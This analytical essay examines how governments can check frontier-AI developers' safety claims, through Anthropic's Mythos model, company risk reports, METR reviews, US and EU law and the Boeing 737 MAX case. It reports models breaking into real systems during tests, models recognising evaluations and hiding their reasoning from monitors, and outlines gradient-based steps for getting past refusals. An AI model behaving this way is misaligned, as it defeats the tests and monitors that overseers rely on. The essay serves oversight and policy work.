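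A regulator that can't design the test can still limit what the developer gains from designing it by setting a stricter standard of proof. If the regulator required 90% confidence that a model is safe, the developer's best test could pass only one in 21 unsafe models, and the approval rate would fall to 33%.

The example assumes that both sides start from the same 30%. Nobody has such a figure for frontier models, and developers are often more optimistic than officials. Alonso and Câmara study persuasion between people who start from different beliefs in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. The developer must also know how much confidence the regulator requires. Robertson models a judge who particularly dislikes convicting the innocent, and finds that the prosecutor then needs to know exactly how strong that dislike is. Few governments have announced a threshold for AI precise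 enough for a company to aim at in this way.

Other assumptions make the regulator's position look better than it is. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor doesn't know in advance whether the defendant is guilty, whereas a developer can try its model privately before choosing a test. Their judge also knows how often the investigation would implicate an innocent person. Nobody may know how often an unsafe AI model would pass a test, partly because a model that recognises the test may behave differently in it. If a regulator believed that 3/7 of unsafe models would pass when in fact all of them would, it would approve every model, including the 70% that are unsafe.

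A company could also report its results dishonestly, by running a test several times and presenting the best run. *Persuasion via weak institutions* describes a central bank that sometimes issues its official report and sometimes a message chosen by a political leader. The firm that reads it cannot tell which it has received.

A regulator can learn much more if it has its own test. The government test in the earlier example passed 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. If a model had passed only the developer's test, the odds that it was safe would be even. Passing the government test as well would raise those odds to 4.5:1, and failing it would lower them to 1:8.

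### Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model to the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through its Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems.

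Anthropic had already briefed senior American officials. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo to warn them. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* notes that the meeting produced no written record or public statement, and that the factual basis for the warning remains undocumented. Although the warning came from senior government officials, it seems to have rested largely on Anthropic's own tests.

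Financial officials were alarmed within days. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) quoted Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, as saying on 14 April that Anthropic might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". Supervisors at the European Central Bank prepared to question banks about the model, Mythos. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reported that Mythos dominated that week's meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Washington, although most of the European regulators there had not been able to test it. "If what they say is true then it is obviously serious," a European banking executive said, adding that it was too early to know.

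Some government bodies responsible for managing the risk from Mythos did not have access to it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect American banks and power plants, had received a briefing but did not have access to the model. The NSA was using it, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. According to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*, no EU government had access when euro-area finance ministers were preparing to discuss the model.

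Authorities acted anyway. In May the British financial regulators and Treasury told firms to fix flaws faster, check their suppliers and make sure their boards understood the risk. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank told banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" (Aaj News, *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks*, 2026). Bailey asked Anthropic to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, which he chairs and which coordinates financial rules for the G20 countries. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June.

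Most financial authorities would probably have responded in much the same way in April if Anthropic had exaggerated, so their judgement was not independent. Britain soon had a partial check on Anthropic's claims. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. In three of ten attempts, it also took over a simulated company network from start to finish, which no earlier model had done. The network had no active defenders, so the institute would not say whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. By July, when Bailey (2026) wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee, the Bank was drawing on UK AISI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the banks it supervises and several AI developers. The letter was more measured than the April speech, and said that success in simulations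 did not by itself show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets.

### What outsiders could confirm

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence two months after the announcement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Anthropic had presented these two skills together.

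For exploits, the review largely confirmed Anthropic's claim. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the benchmark results came from UK AISI and other outside groups, so this is better evidence than the company's own examples, but everyone had to use versions of the model that Anthropic supplied.

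Test results depended on which version of Mythos was used. Some early comparisons put Mythos level with GPT-5.5 because the testers had an earlier, weaker version than the one Anthropic gave to Glasswing's members. UK AISI first reported that Mythos could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment called Cooling Tower. The institute added that this did not show the model was bad at such attacks, and the April version later completed the exercise in three out of ten attempts.

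It was less clear whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Epoch found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The security company AISLE claimed that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer of curl saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools.

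The thousands of flaws Mythos found show that it can find flaws, but not that it is an advance over older models. To show that, Anthropic would have needed to give older models the same budget and the same software. Outsiders couldn't easily run the comparison themselves. Few had access to the model, and Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that 99% of the flaws remained unrepaired, so publishing them would have helped attackers.

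### The case for demonstrations

Demonstrations provide evidence quickly. Bessent and Powell warned the banks nine weeks before Epoch published its review, and Glasswing's members spent those weeks repairing their systems. Officials who had waited for independent evidence would have lost time they might have badly needed.

Demonstrations also persuade people in a way that documents do not. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models had already shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and improved notably again in February 2026. Yet finance ministers did not rearrange their meetings until April. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi writes, "They were warned, but refused to believe," and thinks that the important people now believe. The Pentagon was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time, but Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's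 Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that even officials who disliked the company accepted that its tools mattered for national security.

This is a good argument for acting on alarming demonstrations when the action is cheap and worthwhile anyway. Banks should repair their software whether or not Mythos is seven months ahead of trend, and the British regulators said their May statement introduced no new expectations. If Anthropic had exaggerated, the main harm would have been some hurried maintenance. The argument is weaker for expensive or lasting measures. A developer can also still steer attention towards the danger it has chosen to show, and improve its reputation by doing so. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, called Anthropic's handling of Mythos "a good example of a responsible company" before most European regulators had been able to test the model.

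Speed is a poor reason to accept a reassuring demonstration, because wrongly accepting one may leave a real danger in place. If Anthropic had shown the same finance ministers a version of Mythos that refused every request to attack a bank, the ministers would have learned only that those requests had failed.

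## Safety documents written by the companies they describe

A document lasts longer than a demonstration, so officials can reread it, compare it with the next one and hold the company to what it wrote. Developers produce four main kinds of safety document.

A system card accompanies each new model. A safety framework sets out in advance which abilities the company would treat as dangerous, how it will look for them, and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. A risk report estimates how likely the company's models are to cause a catastrophe as of a certain date, and may include models the company uses only internally. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where operators have to persuade a regulator that their plant is safe.

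Heron's developer might promise in its framework to tighten security for any model that could help a novice make a pathogen. The system card would report that Heron failed the company's biology tests. In its risk report, the company would consider that result when estimating the danger from all its models, and a safety case would argue that the tests were good enough to justify releasing Heron.

Company employees do most of the writing. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. A model is misaligned, roughly, when it acts on aims that its developer would reject. Two colleagues reviewed the work internally, and METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents,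 reviewed it externally. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. This is fair about most of what appears in these documents, but "entirely" is too strong, because UK AISI designs and publishes its own tests.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles a safety case. Its first claim is that the company's models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning that they could not do much harm without leaving signs in their written reasoning or their actions. Further claims are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe misalignment across many situations would probably have come to light, and that monitoring and other safeguards would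 probably stop much of the remaining harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the underlying arithmetic (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). For each type of misalignment,

risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

The total is the sum over all the types. The formula is true by definition, so the accuracy of the total depends on the estimates that go into it. Those estimates are also linked. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities.

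### Choices behind a truthful report

A developer can describe every test accurately and still influence the conclusion through its choice of tests. Anthropic's August report covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz thought it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the main threats, although he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough by themselves. Cyberattacks had alarmed finance ministers in April, but readers who wanted to know about that danger would have had to look elsewhere.

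The developer also decides how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities. Suppose Heron breaks into a test network on 3% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. If the company allows one attempt per network, the success rate in the system card will be 3%. If it allows 100 attempts and counts any success, the rate will be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Both figures are correct. The lower one may better describe the risk from a criminal in a hurry, and the higher one the risk from an intelligence service that can keep trying, but a reader has to know the number of attempts to tell which kind of rate the card gives. The model's tools, instructions and computing budget can affect the result as much as the number of attempts.

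Companies write the thresholds they use to decide how to act on test results. Anthropic's August report lists changes to two of its thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz reads the revised weapons threshold as covering only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise, and not other ways it might help. Even when the wording stays the same, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

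Anthropic published the report on 14 August, but it covers only the period up to 15 July. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and want each finding to come with conditions under which it lapses.

Finally, the company decides what to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive confidential data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a respectable reason, since publishing research methods could speed up the race. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the important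 evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but they have to take METR's word for how the missing evidence supports its conclusions.

### What careful reading can catch

Readers can catch some errors from the documents alone. Suppose Heron's system card reports that the model failed a task 20 times out of 20 and concludes that it cannot do the task. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that succeeds 14% of the time would still fail all 20 attempts about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Readers can also notice when a company promised a test in its framework but never mentions it in the system card, or when a threshold has changed since the previous edition.

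Reviewers do find problems in these documents. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found weak reasoning. It also warned that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, could undermine the assessment of the model's alignment. Anthropic had sent METR a revised version by early March. Mowshowitz complained that the August report several times conceded a version of one of his objections without changing its conclusion. He could see this from the 186-page report alone, without access to the company.

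Readers cannot detect other errors from the text alone. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them online. The company had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the set in August while collecting material for METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at 9.2 million of them, and found no other incidents of similar severity.

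The July announcement gave the wrong number of incidents, but it was consistent and apparently sincere, so nobody could have found the fourth incident by reading it more carefully. An outsider would have needed the transcripts.

The August risk report disclosed a longer-lasting failure. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. A document can accurately describe how a filter works without revealing that someone has failed to switch it on for part of the traffic. An inspector would need the system's logs to discover that, or would have to send forbidden requests through the contractors' accounts.

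Government readers can do useful work with documents alone, particularly if they include statisticians and people who have built tests like those described. This work mainly helps them catch bad arguments and is much less likely to reveal factual errors. A well-written document may even reassure them more than a clumsy one with the same error.

### What the law makes developers hand over

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same thresholds for computation and revenue.

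| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Office that receives filings | Cal OES | DIGIT |
| Registration | None | Large developers must register |
| Public documents | A safety framework, reviewed every year, and a transparency report with each new model | Much the same |
| Confidential filing on internal use | A summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | A summary every three months |
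| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Can the office verify a filing? | The law provides no independent means | The law provides no independent means |

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared these laws with the European rules and a federal bill. It found that both states require confidential risk summaries but not the evaluation data behind them. An official at Cal OES who doubts a summary of Heron's internal risks can ask the company about it, but SB 53 gives the official no right to see the test results or run the model.

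Both laws explicitly cover internal use. Companies must explain in their frameworks how they will manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and they must review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" in this way. Neither law defines "extensively", as Kwon and Casper point out, and neither specifies which changes to a model would require a new disclosure between the regular reports. DIGIT will learn from New York's register which companies to watch, but not which models they have.

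California can penalize a large developer for failing to follow its own framework or for making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest miscount like Anthropic's would probably not be a violation. A developer may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

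The duty is to follow a framework that the company itself wrote, so a cautious company has a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who called the compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Both may be right, since a company can sensibly want room to change its methods in a young field, but officials should then check which of its promises the law would enforce.

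The European Union's AI Act requires more. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep up-to-date technical documentation on its design, training and testing, and give it to the AI Office on request. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

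A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Signatories send the AI Office two main documents:

- A Safety and Security Framework describes how the company assesses risks and decides whether they are acceptable.
- A Model Report, normally due by the time the model goes on the market, gives the company's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must include evaluation results, with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

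The first report of a serious incident is due within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm.

The random samples are a minor part of the Code, but they matter more than that suggests. A developer that picks its own examples can show Heron at its best. With a random sample, officials might see that the automatic scorer marked correct answers wrong, or that the model gave up after two minutes because a tool was broken. They would still depend on the company to run a sensible test and draw the sample honestly.

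The Code leaves important decisions to the developer. Signatories must update a Model Report when a change materially affects their safety argument, but Kwon and Casper note that the signatories decide what counts as material. The detailed Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market, so the general framework is the main document for a model that stays inside the company. Unlike the two American states, the Commission can demand further documents and test models itself. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028.

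### METR's review of Anthropic's report

Anthropic's August risk report gave outsiders an unusual chance to compare a company's public account with a fuller one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed its misalignment section for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They did not have the broader access that Anthropic promised outside evaluators in September. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had drawn on staff interviews and an internal review as well as the unredacted report.

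Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes in response to the company's comments and kept all its conclusions. However, the same terms would have let Anthropic block a harsher review.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well. This reasoning makes their agreement less reassuring, because developers are working hard to make their models more capable.

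In June, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 through an online connection. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it occasionally misread detailed instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were too few and too easy to put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

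The October reviewers were much more critical of the risk report as evidence. They called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The second criticism is more serious for a government, because if the report would have read much the same for more dangerous models, it is weak evidence that these are safe.

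The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the formula for risk, weaker monitoring can make a large difference. If, to use invented numbers, a model has a 1% chance of attempting something catastrophic and monitoring would stop 90% of such attempts, the remaining risk is 0.1%. If monitoring would stop only half, the risk is 0.5%, five times as high. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of what monitors miss could help someone evade them. But officials who had only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring and found nothing in the text to correct that impression.

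METR's earlier reviews also relied partly on outside evidence. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but it relied on outside evidence because it found the report's own evidence inadequate. In the March review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) was confident partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

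Anthropic's August report disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that the company intended to use only internally. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Outsiders have to rely much more on the company's document for Model 2 than for Mythos 5, because they can compare a report on Mythos 5 with the experience of millions of users.

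### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation's system of safety documents is much older and stronger than AI's, yet one of aviation's worst failures began with an outdated description from the manufacturer. In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

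The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but it has too few engineers to examine every part, so the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, overseen by an FAA office of fewer than 50 people. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

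The software was called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In Boeing's original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed signals from two kinds of sensor, and could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time.

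Flight tests in 2016 showed that the aircraft also needed correction at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. Boeing also removed one of the two signals, so a single faulty sensor measuring the angle of the nose to the oncoming air could set the system off.

According to the inspector general, Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. They therefore continued to rely on a description of a weaker system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing's certification documents never assessed MCAS as a complete, integrated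 function. It blamed "extensive and fragmented documentation" for some of the difficulty in judging whether the aircraft met the rules.

Delegation had other weaknesses. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) describes a 2012 Boeing simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Boeing's tests of pilots' reactions had left out the many cockpit alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

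In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. But the certification engineers could have made their mistake even if the original description of MCAS was accurate when Boeing wrote it, because the design later changed.

The case closely fits the definition of independence. The engineers' judgement about MCAS should have changed when the system became four times as powerful, but it did not, because none of their sources of information reflected the change. A summary of Heron's risks could go out of date in the same way if the company gave the model new tools or removed a safeguard a week after filing the summary. The state laws' failure to specify which changes require a new disclosure is therefore a serious omission. In December 2020, Congress tried to fix the equivalent weakness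 in aviation by requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them.

Aviation also offers some evidence in favour of relying on manufacturers. Very few passengers died on American airlines between 2010 and 2018, under a certification system that delegated heavily to manufacturers. But airlines and accident investigators constantly produced their own evidence, and the FAA could demand any document and fly the aircraft before approving it. The offices that receive reports on frontier AI have far fewer ways to check them, particularly before a model's release.

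### What company documents are good for

A published document commits the company to a definite position. METR could criticise Anthropic's argument claim by claim because the company had set it out that way, and critics could point to the two changed thresholds because the report listed them. Officials who had only spoken privately with the same staff would have found it harder to show later what the company had told them.

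Written claims can also create liability under SB 53 and, if the company sells shares to the public, under laws against misleading investors. Penalties of $1 million are small for a company with billions in revenue, but a lawsuit could force it to produce internal records. The threat of a lawsuit may also lead lawyers to remove claims specific enough to be proved wrong.

The benefits of these documents are clearest when they report bad news. Anthropic's August report disclosed the gap in its biological filters and the existence of Model 2, and it raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A company has little reason to invent such problems. Mowshowitz, initially sceptical of these reports, came to view Anthropic more favourably because it had revealed so many mistakes that it did not have to disclose. This was on the condition that the company was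 not silently leaving out the worst ones.

A company preparing documents for someone else can also find problems it did not know about. Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident because METR was going to read the transcripts. When a government asks for records, the developer may therefore learn something too, even if government staff never open most of the files.

Comparing these documents over time is difficult. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or disprove. The science is too young, and it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on an alignment test is well behaved or has merely learned to pass. Officials can see from the move from "very low" to "low" that Anthropic became more worried between February and August, but the change is hard to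 interpret because the company had also released or built new models, learned of past failures and rewritten parts of its method. Its next report will be easier to compare if the company also applies the old method to the new models, so that readers can see how much of any change comes from the models.

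## Levels of access to the model itself

Officials can check many of the claims in a system card if they can use the model it describes. How much they can check depends on their level of access, which may range from using an ordinary customer account to working inside the company.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gave the standard account of why the level of access matters. At the time, outside testers of the leading models mostly had black-box access, meaning they could only send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as its training data, its code and the company's own test results. Casper and colleagues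 concluded that black-box testing alone was too weak for a rigorous audit, and that auditors should always disclose what access they had.

Google had already taken the opposing view while lobbying the European Union in 2021. The paper quotes it as claiming that there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

### Asking questions

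An agency that buys the public product can find out what any customer could get from it. It usually can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, because black-box access doesn't show how the parts of a system behave separately. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, since the thief could run the model without the filter. The developer controls which version is on sale, and it can close the agency's account. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

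Query access before release lets officials ask the same questions while the company can still fix the model or delay it. They cannot be sure the public will get the version they tested, but they can partly check by keeping some questions secret and asking them again after release. If the answers differ noticeably, something has changed, though officials can't tell what from the answers alone. The developer chooses which version officials test and when, and it can limit the number of questions.

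Testing a version with reduced safeguards helps an agency distinguish what a model can't do from what it refuses to do. Suppose Heron, an invented Californian model, completes 5% of an agency's hacking tasks with its normal safeguards and 80% with them reduced. The agency has learned that Heron is good at hacking and that the normal safeguards stop most attempts by people as skilled as its own staff. It needs both results to learn this, because it might mistake the 5% alone for a lack of hacking ability, and the 80% alone doesn't measure how well the safeguards protect the public. A low score with reduced safeguards would still be ambiguous, because the developer decides what to remove and the model may still refuse some tasks it could do.

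These are all forms of black-box access, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues should be the minimum for any audit. Auditors can put new questions to the model instead of relying on records of old ones, and the same methods work on any system, whatever is inside it. The results are certain to match how the system would behave in practice only if the developer has supplied the system that people actually use and that system behaves the same way when it is being tested. The paper therefore overstates the case when it describes the results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behavior.

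### Reading, retraining and opening the model

Most current models write out some reasoning before they answer. If Heron fails to break into a network, its final answer may not show whether it lacked the skill, gave up early or never seriously tried. Its written reasoning may show which, and may also show that Heron had guessed it was being tested.

The developer decides whether testers see a model's original reasoning, a summary of it or nothing. *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses methods of governing AI systems in use, found that three of four vendors exposed reasoning in some form. Its two raters disagreed about whether this made monitoring a model's reasoning ready for use, partly because testers can't necessarily trust the reasoning they read, which may omit what actually produced the answer. The paper kept the more favourable rating but recorded the method as a weak defence.

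Visible reasoning is also becoming less informative. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, adds that some properties that monitoring relies on have weakened faster than the institute anticipated. Officials may therefore learn less from the same access than they did last year.

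Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Testers use it to look for dormant abilities, which a model has but does not normally show. If Heron fails a set of biology problems but passes after training on 200 worked answers to different problems, it probably had most of the knowledge already, because 200 examples are too few to teach much biology. The result after fine-tuning is a good guide to what a thief could do with the weights, but a poor guide to what the public product can do if customers can't fine-tune it. If Heron still fails, that is better evidence of inability than an ordinary failure, though other examples might have worked. When the training runs on the developer's computers, the developer can restrict the examples and see what the testers are looking for.

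Inspecting a model's internals means working with the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, which researchers call activations. Testers can record them, alter them and see how the output changes. They can also calculate gradients, which give the effect that a tiny change in each number would have on the output. Someone trying to get past Heron's refusals by hand rewrites the request and hopes. With gradients, a tester can:

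1. measure how far the model is from giving the forbidden answer;
2. calculate which changes to the request would probably bring it closer;
3. try the most promising changes, keep the best one and start again.

According to Casper and colleagues, white-box attacks find unusual failures more reliably and efficiently than black-box attacks, so withstanding them is a harder test. But nobody can yet decode all the information and goals represented in a large model's activations, so evaluators who search them for deception may miss it because they are looking for the wrong signs.

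The developer can allow all this without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy it. In their comparison of methods, this supports every test that full white-box access does. However, if the company owns the computers, it can watch the work and stop it.

### Holding the weights or working inside the company

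An agency with its own copy of the weights can run these tests in private, repeat them years later and continue them after a dispute with the company. This gives it infrastructure authority as well as design authority. But the agency cannot learn from the weights what data the company used, what filters it adds to the product or whether it has a stronger model, and the developer still decides which file to hand over.

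The main objection to giving governments access to a model's weights is that the weights could be stolen. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, as saying that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. A government's copy would give thieves a second target. The risk of theft is a strong argument against sending weights to many national institutes, but a weaker one against letting their staff work on a copy in a secure room.

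A person working inside the company can learn things that no test of a single model would reveal, such as which other models exist and how many failed runs preceded a published result. But this access doesn't include everything that holding the weights allows. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, outside-the-box access doesn't support tests that need the model itself, while white-box access doesn't support checks on the company's data, methods or source code. An official who could read every record about Heron without being able to run it would know a great deal about what the staff believed, but could not test those beliefs on the model. The company would still control which offices and files the official could access, and perhaps what the official could publish.

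### Who has access, and by what right

| | CAISSI (United States) | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal footing | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Voluntary cooperation by developers | Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act |
| Unreleased models | Yes, under the agreements | Yes, when developers agree | Doubtful, because the Act mainly covers models on the market |
| Access it is known to have had | Versions with safeguards reduced or removed | Versions with safeguards off, and probably some visible reasoning | Unclear; the law allows it to demand even source code |
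| If a developer refuses | No penalty for refusing | No penalty for refusing | The Commission can fine it |

The American agreements of May 2026 cover tests before and after release, joint research and work in classified environments. NIST reports that evaluators from across the government may take part, and that they give feedback through a group of national security specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce. The centre had also renegotiated its older agreements to follow the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, and another administration could presumably renegotiate them again. The secretary has also made the centre the industry's main point of contact in government, which is a slightly awkward position for a tester.

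UK AISI has not asked for legal powers over developers and relies instead on being useful to them. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Its access to models' reasoning appears to go beyond what customers get, since *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites an evaluation that OpenAI published with the institute in GPT-6 Astra's system card, on how easily monitors could oversee the model.

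The European powers are much stronger on paper. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can require access to the model through an online interface or other technical means, including source code.

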